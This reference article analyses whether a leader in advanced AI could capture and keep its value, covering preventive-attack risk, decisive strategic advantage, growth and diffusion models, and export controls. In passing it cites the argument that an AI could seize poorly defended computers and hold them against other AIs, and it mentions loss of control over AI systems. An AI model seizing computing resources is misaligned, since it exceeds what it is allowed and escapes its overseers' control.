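# Whether a leading actor could capture and hold the value created by advanced AI

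## What a state would expect to gain from dominance in AI

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but the term usually means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at least as well as people. Governments are interested partly because of the economic growth and medical advances AGI could bring, and partly because many strategists expect it to change the balance of power between states. The *prize of dominance* is how much better off an actor would be with dominance in AI than without it.

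In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". "Overwhelming" and "enduring" are separate claims, and either could be false. A state that believes both has a strong reason to race and perhaps a reason to attack a rival.

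### Preventive attack

A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a feared future shift of power when the other side is not about to strike. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Levy sums up the reasoning as "better now than later", meaning that a state in relative decline would rather fight than wait and face a stronger opponent. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is made by a state that thinks an attack on it is imminent and wants to strike first. Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 were preventive because they were aimed at a nuclear capability that neither country yet had. Levy also counts Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as preventive, though weaker states rarely attack stronger ones for this reason.

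Karl Mueller applies the idea to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them, using methods such as missiles, cyberattacks, covert sabotage and assassination. Mueller argues that a state might attack either to stop a rival that seems about to win or, if it already has AGI, to keep everyone else from getting it.

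In both cases, leaders would multiply, however roughly, how much an attack would change their odds of ending up ahead by the value they place on winning. They would then weigh the result against what they expect to lose from the attack and any retaliation. Their beliefs about the value of winning can therefore affect the decision as much as their beliefs about missiles. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers slight evidence for this. It reports a series of exercises on how the US government might react to the arrival of AGI, in which participants who thought AGI conferred a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The exercises were role-play, and "more aggressive" need not mean an attack, but the result is consistent with this reasoning.

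In Levy's account, a declining state is more tempted to strike when the shift of power is permanent than when it is temporary. A strike also loses much of its appeal if the target can rebuild within a few years.

### Total value, kept share and holding cost

Discussions of "winning" AI tend to conflate the total value AI creates, the share of it from which a leader can exclude others, and the cost of continuing to exclude them. The figure usually quoted is the total. For example, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explains the intensity of the competition partly by citing estimates of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. Those estimates cover the whole world, including hospitals that diagnose faster and farmers who get better advice. Most of these beneficiaries live outside the leading country and would keep most of their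 gains whoever led. A state deciding whether to fight for the lead should consider the share from which it could exclude others, net of the cost of excluding them, which may be much less than the total.

How much smaller depends on what kind of good provides the value. Economists call a good *excludable* if its holder can stop others from using it, and *rival* if one user's use leaves less of it for others. Land is both, because two governments cannot both rule and tax the same province, and one can keep the other out with an army, though it has to maintain a garrison there. A chip is also both, because nobody else can use the capacity that one laboratory's computation is taking up, and the owner can keep others from using the chip.

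Any number of laboratories, however, can use the same technique, such as a better way of training a model, without leaving less of it for the others. Its discoverer can exclude them only by keeping it secret or by persuading a court to enforce a patent, and nobody can take back a secret once it is out. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) bases a theory of economic growth on these properties, describing technology as a "nonrival, partially excludable good". If techniques were not excludable at all, no company would pay to discover them for profit. Because they are only partly excludable, the discoverer usually captures less than the discovery's full value.

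Advanced AI combines parts that can be copied with physical resources that can't. A trained model is a file of numbers that a thief could copy without removing it from its owner's machines, so in that respect it resembles a technique. Running the model for millions of users takes chips and electricity, which are rival, meaning that what one party uses is unavailable to others. Much of the strategic argument about AI depends on which part carries the value. Dominance will be hard to keep if the value is mostly in the file and the know-how, but a leader might hold on for longer if it is mostly in the data centres. The idea that the winner takes everything fits territory best, and AI is less like territory than anything else states have fought over in this way.

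Keeping a lead in AI is also expensive and difficult. The leader has to guard its laboratories, vet staff, police exports and put up with resentment from the countries it shuts out. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes from a stylised economic framework that controls on dangerous AI capabilities can weaken even when policy stays the same, and that export controls may delay the spread of these capabilities without containing it permanently. Rivals will try to make the controls weaken faster. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Beijing is probably making similar plans in case the United States does.

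### A formula for the prize

The following formula is this reference's own illustration, with made-up numbers. Let V be the total yearly gain from AI, and s the extra share of it that dominance lets the leader keep. The leader's yearly advantage is then

v = sV

If AI creates a total value of 1,000 and the leading state keeps 10% of it, the state's gain is v = 100. The gain is the same if the total is 10,000 and the state keeps 1%. A forecast that AI will be ten times more valuable therefore can't be used to estimate the state's gain without an estimate of the share it would keep.

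The advantage changes over time. It erodes at a yearly rate d as rivals catch up, and grows at a rate g if the economy behind it expands or the lead feeds on itself. A gain that lies in the future counts for less than one today, by a discount rate r. After t years the advantage is worth v × e^((g − d − r)t) in today's terms. Adding this up over all future years gives the prize, before any holding cost:

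v / (r + d − g), provided that r + d is greater than g.

If growth is at least as fast as erosion and discounting combined, the prize's total value grows without limit, so any estimate depends on how far ahead the state looks. With v = 100, no erosion, a discount rate of 5% and growth of 10%, the advantage is worth about 1,300 over ten years and about 7,000 over thirty. Two governments could agree on every fact about AI and still value the prize differently because one plans further ahead. Levy makes the related point that elected leaders may discount distant costs because they can leave them to their successors.

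Suppose instead that growth is zero, the discount rate is still 5%, and holding the position costs 20 a year. Without erosion, an advantage of 100 a year is worth 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 and the holding cost is 20 / 0.05 = 400, so the net gain is 1,600. With erosion at a continuous rate of 50% a year, the yearly advantage falls to about 61 after one year, 37 after two and 22 after three. It drops below the yearly holding cost after about 3.2 years. The leader does best to give up the position then, with a discounted net gain of about 91. If it kept paying indefinitely, it would end up about 218 worse off than if it had never held the position.

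| Erosion per year | Leader does best to give up after | Net prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 1,600 |
| 10% | 16.1 years | 386 |
| 25% | 6.4 years | 175 |
| 50% | 3.2 years | 91 |

Most of the loss occurs at low rates of erosion. A lead that eroded by only 10% a year would leave a state recognisably ahead for a decade, but the state would still lose about three quarters of the prize. Whether a lead erodes at all therefore matters more than how fast it erodes.

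Real leads erode less evenly than the formula assumes, since a single theft can cause in an afternoon the loss that the formula spreads over years. The illustration also treats the holding cost as what a leader must pay to keep any advantage at all. In practice, the spending slows the erosion, and a leader would want to know by how much before paying.

Abraham and colleagues' game-theoretic model of the AI race contains the closest published equivalent of this prize. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The country that gets AGI first receives A, the present value of developing and using it, and the other receives B, the value it gets as the technology spreads. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophe through misuse, loss of control over the system, or war. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance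 of being first from one half to 1 − x, where x is below one half, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. When the gain is larger than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When c is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, provided each side trusts the other to keep to it.

Suppose that accelerating raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, that the shared cost is 100, and that the figures from the table stand in for A − B. With a prize of 1,600, the gain from accelerating is 320, and restraint collapses. With a prize of 91, the gain is about 18, and restraint can hold, even though the technology is equally dangerous in both cases. The prize is an imperfect substitute for A − B, because A − B compares coming first with coming second, and a state might also end up in a world where nobody dominates.

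### Whose prize, and whose fear

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries steer their own companies. That makes the mathematics manageable, but it obscures whether the leader would be a state, a firm or a bloc of allies. If a firm dominated AI, it would earn the profits, and its home government would gain only tax revenue and whatever strategic use it could make of the firm. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by an American laboratory. A bloc could hold more of the supply chain than any one country and so exclude outsiders more effectively, but its members would have to divide the proceeds, and each would be a possible source of leaks.

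A *small group within a state* could gain a great deal from dominance in AI even if the country gains almost nothing, because what the group takes from its fellow citizens benefits the group but not the country. That group might also be the one making the state's decisions.

A state might also attack to deny dominance to a rival rather than to capture the gains for itself. The motive to capture depends on v, the erosion rate and the holding cost, while the motive to deny depends on the harm a dominant rival would do to the state, which need not equal the rival's gain. In the worked case the leader's advantage lasts 3.2 years and is worth 91, but if those years were enough to disarm a neighbour permanently, the neighbour's loss could be many times larger. Erosion quite reliably weakens the motive to capture, but it weakens the motive to deny only if the victim can expect to recover once the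 lead has gone. Britain reasoned roughly this way in the mid-1930s. Levy reports that the expectation that power would shift towards Germany only temporarily was critical to the policy of appeasement.

A government that feared an accident in a rival's laboratory might want to stop the work even if it thought dominance worthless, because the cost c in the game falls on both countries whoever builds the dangerous system. Mueller suggests, by contrast, that China could be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, take what it can by espionage, and then put the technology to better use. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge war unlikely in absolute terms but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

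### Three views of the prize

There are three main views on how large the prize is. The first is that a lead in AI can compound through better systems, wider use and reinvested profits until the follower can no longer catch up, so that g stays high and d stays low. Sytsma (2026) sets out this view in *Decisive Economic Advantage* but does not treat this outcome as inevitable. The second is that rivals will imitate and invest as they have with earlier technologies, so techniques will spread and most of the value will go to others. The engineer Eric Drexler takes a similar position, arguing that AI could create enough abundance that fighting over shares would not be worthwhile. The third is that the leader would gain wealth and weapons but could not use them to establish workable rule over other countries. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that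 neither new weapons nor higher productivity would let a state take over the territory or government of a country that has nuclear weapons and has deployed them properly.

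## The case that a lead in AI compounds and can be held

People who expect a lead in AI to last usually argue that AI speeds up the work of building better AI, so whoever is ahead also moves faster than everyone behind. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". According to the paper's survey of expert statements, people who hold it expect that once AI systems do most AI research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow, making even a small lead insurmountable. They also assume that the leader can keep control of what it has built, which many experts doubt.

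US officials sometimes use similar language. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) opens with how industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest because of the Industrial Revolution, and describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

### Why a small lead might be decisive

The usual vocabulary for this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the project that has them. Whether any project gets one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably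 finish before the second has started, but if it takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time and none is likely to get far enough ahead.

Bostrom's example of an intermediate case supposes that the transition takes a year and that the nearest rival starts six months after the leader. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the system reaches a crossover and begins to contribute more to its own improvement than outside researchers do. The rest of the transition takes only three months. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. The follower is always six months behind, but from month 12 to month 15 it faces a superintelligent opponent while its own system still depends mostly on human researchers. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable competing projects and make its control permanent.

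Bostrom accepts that imitation works against a leader, but doubts that its effect must grow as the gap widens. A follower may fall too far behind to make use of what it copies, and a project staffed by AI systems would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. How often either would happen is an open question.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group, agreed that very fast change would produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if the value of AI research suddenly soared. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's.

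### Gradual progress and a fixed lag

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden leap. He accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and still put the chance that a project could do this at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo starts from the claim that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did then, and if it were a hundred times faster, about four months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

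The arithmetic of a fixed lag shows why the pace matters so much. Suppose leader and follower move along the same growth path, with the follower a time L behind, and that output doubles every D. The leader's output is then 2^(L/D) times the follower's. With a lag of six months:

| Time for output to double | Leader's output divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 4 |
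| 1 month | 64 |

At roughly the growth rates of recent history, a six-month lag makes little difference to output. If output doubled every month, the same lag would leave the follower with 1/64 of the leader's output. The leader would then have far more resources to turn into weapons, though output isn't the same as military power.

This only helps the leader if the lag stays at six months while everything else speeds up. Kokotajlo argued that it could, because people would still do the spying and leaking at a human pace, and projects wouldn't face ten times more pressure to make money by selling products that others could copy. DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year, showed that a laboratory could run on its backers' money for years. A leader could therefore keep its discoveries secret while using everything others published.

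Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If the rival's pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas keep it less than four months behind. Progress is now ten times faster, so four months produce roughly as much progress as three years did before, and the acceleration alone does not increase the leader's advantage.

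Kokotajlo compares two competing AI projects to identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The same is true of the projects if each relies only on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that its rival can also use, the gap in time shrinks dramatically, as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The belief that a gap "can only grow" is therefore safer when applied to distance than to time. To keep its lead in time, a leader has to produce a large part of the world's relevant progress itself.

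Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive in such a world and that leads of this length are reasonably common. He suggests that one corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough. Christiano agreed that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily, and objected mainly to the idea that a company could. The two are therefore closer on whether a state could do it, which is the case that matters for preventive attack. But states have more trouble than companies keeping their technology from leaking. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that England had failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because whole economies leak far more than AI projects do.

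### Growth that speeds up with size

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, describes how a country might reach the same position without attacking anyone. Davidson presents the conclusions as tentative and leaves military responses aside.

Today an economy can't easily turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, because it could spend its output on building more of both, and they would produce more output in turn. Davidson expects this loop to make growth *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, though the essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. (Sytsma's RAND model rests on a related loop, in which the leader reinvests its gains in computing power.)

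Under ordinary exponential growth at a shared rate, relative size never changes. An economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Suppose instead that the growth rate is proportional to size, so that an economy with output Y grows at a rate of kY. An economy that starts at Y0 then has, after t years, an output of

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1 and k is 0.01, the larger one initially grows at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%.

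| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The countries' relative output seems to change little for a generation, and then the smaller country's output becomes negligible next to the larger country's, even though it has nearly doubled. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe the period before physical limits start to constrain growth.

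The smaller country reaches an output of 2 in year 50, which is where the larger one started. It follows the same curve and stays exactly 50 years behind. So Davidson's growth argument is a form of the fixed-lag argument in which the difference in starting size sets the lag. In the essay's more realistic example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of around 3%. If both eventually double their output every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

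The calculation assumes that neither country trades with or learns from the other. Davidson drops these assumptions in turn.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

If countries trade, growth rises with the size of the trading bloc, not of each country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely cut the others off. Above that threshold, it also has strong bargaining power, because it can threaten to stop trading and would still outgrow the others if it did.

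Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass the threshold by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or a share of a little over 70%. The same calculation for China, starting from 20%, gives two thirds. This is a weak basis for a forecast because it uses one country's experience over four centuries. Britain also still produced less than a tenth of the world's output in 1900, so its history is weak evidence of how a country that already has a quarter might get past half.

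A bloc could start closer. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5%, a majority the bloc would lose if any one of them left.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and an American economy that cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden break that reduces output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it might recover quickly. Recovery would take about 19 months if output doubled every year, and less than seven weeks if it doubled every month. The leader could also decouple gradually, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that preserves its lead.

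This reply depends on the damage being about equal on both sides. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its former level while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up the same size. The leader could well lose more, because its growth would depend heavily on chips, and the supply chain for chips runs through many countries.

### Diffusion and precedent

Davidson takes the third objection most seriously. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build just by announcing o1 and publishing a graph of how its performance improved when it did more computation before answering. Customers who pay for access to a model can train their own on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see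 how it works.

A government that wanted to stop its country's technology from spreading abroad would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales. When an American firm sells advanced technology to a German one, both gain, but other firms outside the United States also learn something about how to make it. Neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to care about that, so the government would have to block such sales against the wishes of companies competing for foreign customers and of voters who would be poorer as a result.

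These forgone sales are a cost of holding the lead, and possibly a very large one. A country could therefore outgrow the rest of the world and still be poorer than if it had kept trading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that free trade would give the leader 60 out of a world total of 110, and that blocking it would give the leader 55 out of 85. Blocking trade would raise the leader's share from 55% to 65% but leave its people poorer. Davidson notes that the country might still end up richer in the very long run if it holds a larger share once growth levels off, but might not if continued trade would have let the whole world level off higher. A government therefore has much less reason to block trade if it wants prosperity than if it values power over others.

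Davidson thinks two kinds of actor might make the effort. A small group that had seized power, with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy, could impose the necessary discipline. Or the United States and its allies could agree to shut out authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with export controls on chips.

The last objection is that the first bloc would set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join the first bloc might foresee this and refuse. Davidson's best answers are that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government can stop its regions from splitting off. The second answer seems sound. The first is harder to rely on, because the ideology would have to keep every member in the bloc for it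 to stay above half.

### Resources in space

Davidson separately argues that a country could use resources in space to make its lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was ahead when large-scale industry in space became possible could claim much of the rest, along with the materials of the solar system.

If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of them, and its share of output wouldn't change. To become dominant, it would need some winner-takes-all effect, such as an advantage for whoever arrives first. Davidson considers this plausible but leaves it open. Other countries would also have strong reasons to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

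A country that had already outgrown the others would still have reason to claim resources in proportion to its share of the world economy. Technological progress presumably stops somewhere, and followers would then catch up. But a leader that had claimed 90% of the solar system while it temporarily made up 90% of the world economy would keep what it had claimed. Unlike techniques, sunlight and ore are rival goods that an owner can keep others from using, so claiming them would turn a temporary lead into an advantage that could last.

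### How much effort it would take

Davidson concludes that the country leading in AI, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow all other countries combined, but only with "a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading. It is unclear whether the leader would make that effort, and Davidson is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep an American-led bloc from passing 90% of world output.

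Davidson also considers whether a single company could do it, and finds this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". A firm with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI would have to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns (about $400 trillion) before its monopoly ended. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months left, it would need to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. It would have only about $1.7 trillion if its capital doubled in about a year, the pace Davidson expected soon after AGI. Davidson later added that the AI available by then might be well past AGI, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

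In a comment on the essay, Kokotajlo disputed that holding a lead would take so much effort. If a country is advancing at a hundred times the normal speed and a foreign firm still needs a year or two to reverse-engineer its products, the copies will be far out of date. He also expected fewer secrets to leak. Once AI systems do the research, no human employee knows the important secrets, so spies have nobody to recruit, and it should be easier to keep secrets within a set of AI systems than within an entire industry of people. Hacking a more advanced rival would be harder too. On this view, a country with a long enough head start would keep its lead with little effort, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

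Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would become less effective but thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion. Selling products and publishing results probably matter more, and companies would keep doing both because AI is worth most when combined with things the companies don't have. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by directing, for example, German workers in German factories. The new robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation and the government could tax the proceeds. If several AI companies competed for this business, their foreign partners might capture most of the gains.

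Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree partly because they make different assumptions about who has good AI, and when. Kokotajlo assumed a leader with superintelligence and followers with human engineers. Davidson assumed that followers would also have capable AI, bought from the leader or from a second-placed rival, in which case copying should speed up along with invention. He granted that followers six months behind during the fastest period might be too slow to copy the leader. But that period would end, and if rebuilding the world's industry took years longer, they would have time to catch up. A supplier such as ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that the leader would use those months to sabotage its rivals, which Davidson considered perhaps Kokotajlo's strongest point. However, if the leader has to attack its rivals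 to stay ahead, peaceful growth alone would not have preserved its lead.

Whether governments meet Davidson's condition can be observed. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), Leicht argues that the United States has started to restrict foreign access to its best models. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its Mythos model to a short list of organisations, none of them foreign, and the US government intervened when it tried to widen the list. By late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. Leicht expects such delays to compound, particularly in cyber defence or financial trading, where firms' AIs compete directly and being slightly worse can mean losing outright. By the fixed-lag arithmetic, a two-month lead means about 12% more output if output doubles every year, and four times as much if it doubles every month. At present growth rates it means less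 than half a percent more, so the compounding depends on an acceleration in the wider economy that hasn't happened yet.

The US government went further in June. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the Commerce Department had cut off foreign users after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The government can evidently close off a frontier model within days of its release. But Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them.

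Controls on chips have been more persistent. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. This is close to the version Davidson thinks most likely, in which a bloc tries to outgrow its authoritarian rivals. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States to promoting worldwide adoption of its technology for legitimate commercial purposes.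 Each resulting sale earns money for an American company and, if Davidson is right about diffusion, gives the buyer's country some help catching up.

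## The case that techniques spread and most of the value goes to others

A leader in AI could lose the value of its lead in two ways. Rivals could learn to build the same systems, which would end the lead, though secrecy might prevent this. Buyers could also keep most of the benefit, even if the leader kept its methods secret and had no competitors. If a machine that nobody else can make saves a factory 100 a year and rents for 30, the factory's owner gains 70 without knowing how the machine works. In the earlier formula for the prize, imitation raises the erosion rate d, and buyers' gains lower the leader's share s.

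### Whether one project could keep its insights to itself

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog in 2008 how much AI projects would copy one another. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its own system so quickly that it would go from obscurity to overwhelming power within weeks. Hanson (2008) put the chance of this at less than 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

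Hanson argued that the best competitor in any field tends to get far ahead of the rest when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead tends to be small when information leaks, and smaller still when competitors share standards that help them use what leaks. Trade also narrows the lead, because some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more by then.

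Hanson's example of a project that should have pulled ahead, if any could, was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart's team built computer tools, including the mouse, to make people more productive, and the team could use them to build better tools. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought the project failed to pull ahead because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

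Yudkowsky replied that AI projects would have little to learn from each other. Two systems with different designs might each form a concept of an apple, but they would in effect store it in different languages, so neither could use the other's. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on a standard. He distinguished a system's *architecture*, its basic design, from its *content*, the many smaller pieces of knowledge it accumulates. If most developers shared an architecture and progress came mainly from adding content, AI as a whole could advance very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a lone project would need a long run of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough.

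Hanson was wrong to call it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, since today's language models acquire much of their ability in roughly that way. He was more accurate about standards. Most leading language models are variants of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and they learn from overlapping collections of human writing. A training method discovered in one laboratory is therefore often useful in another, as Hanson's argument requires.

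Hanson's case is much weaker for the machines that run AI than for techniques. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could seize poorly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs.

### Inventing a technology and using it widely

Imitation matters more if most of the gain comes from using a technology rather than inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technological revolutions have shifted power toward states that got *general-purpose technologies* into use across their whole economies, which takes decades. These are technologies, such as electricity, that keep improving and gain uses in many industries. The older view is that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting monopoly profits while its lead lasts.

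In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States, which was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes such differences in spreading technology largely to education and training. A country needs many competent engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses, and having the most brilliant inventors doesn't guarantee that it will have those engineers.

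If this is right, reaching AGI first would be worth less than strategists suppose, because a rival could take the technique and make better use of it. But in Ding's theory one country still pulls ahead, and its advantage may last because a workforce's skills are harder to steal than a design. AI might also weaken the theory by doing the adapting itself, since a country short of engineers could then use AI systems instead. Even so, the country with the best AI systems would also have the best substitutes for engineers.

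The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Hospitals, for example, have to establish that a system is safe before relying on it. Organisations also have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades.

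Slow adoption gives followers time to catch up. Suppose a follower gets a model one year after the leader, and each country needs ten years to put it to full use. The leader is only about a tenth of the way through when the follower starts. If adoption took six months, the leader would have finished before the follower began. This part of the argument depends on how quickly people and institutions change, so rapid progress in AI since the essay appeared doesn't refute it. But that progress makes it more likely that AI will speed up adoption as well.

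Drexler, who also doubts that a leader could keep most of the gains, expects this to happen. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that AI will remove many apparent bottlenecks by replacing whole processes and bypassing organisations that are slow to change. A state seeking military superiority might not need broad adoption anyway, because it could concentrate on a few laboratories, arms factories and command centres, which a determined government could probably reorganise faster than an entire economy.

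### How much innovators keep

The best-known estimate of how much value innovators keep comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he studied the profits that firms earn from innovation above a normal return on their capital. These are called Schumpeterian profits after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought firms innovate because they hope to earn them.

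The model starts with a competitive industry in which a product costs 100 to make and sells for about 100. One firm then finds a way to make it for 80. The firm can't charge more than 100, because competitors can still use the old method, and it may have to charge much less if it needs to win customers or if others quickly copy part of the improvement. If the innovator keeps a fraction α of the cost saving at first, the initial price is 80 + 20α.

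The innovator's margin shrinks at a yearly rate λ as patents expire, rivals imitate, and newer methods replace the innovator's. The saving continues because nobody goes back to the old method, so buyers receive a growing share of it. Nordhaus applied the model to American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and estimated α at about 7% and λ at about 20% a year.

| Years after the innovation | Price | Innovator's margin | Buyers' saving |
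|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.40 | 1.40 | 18.60 |
| 5 | 80.52 | 0.52 | 19.48 |
| 10 | 80.19 | 0.19 | 19.81 |

To get the innovator's share of the total, one adds up both streams over time. If the yearly saving is S and r is the discount rate minus the growth of the market, the saving is worth S / r in today's terms and the innovator's profit is worth αS / (r + λ). The innovator's share is therefore

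αr / (r + λ)

Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations. A simplified version of his model gives that figure at a net discount rate of about 9%, and 1.2% at a rate of 4%. Even if innovators' margins never shrank, they would keep only 7%, so most of the value goes to others from the start.

The estimate doesn't cleanly separate the two mechanisms. Buyers keep so much partly because imitators compete the price down, and imitation can be fast. Surveys by the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals often had detailed information about a new product within about a year. Buyers may keep less when nobody can imitate the product. Suppose that buyers value a new product at different amounts, spread evenly from 0 to 100, that it costs nothing to make, and that no older product can substitute for it. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same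 price earns the most by charging 50. It then keeps two thirds of the gains from the sales it makes, and buyers get the other third. If it could charge each buyer a different price, it could keep almost all of the gains.

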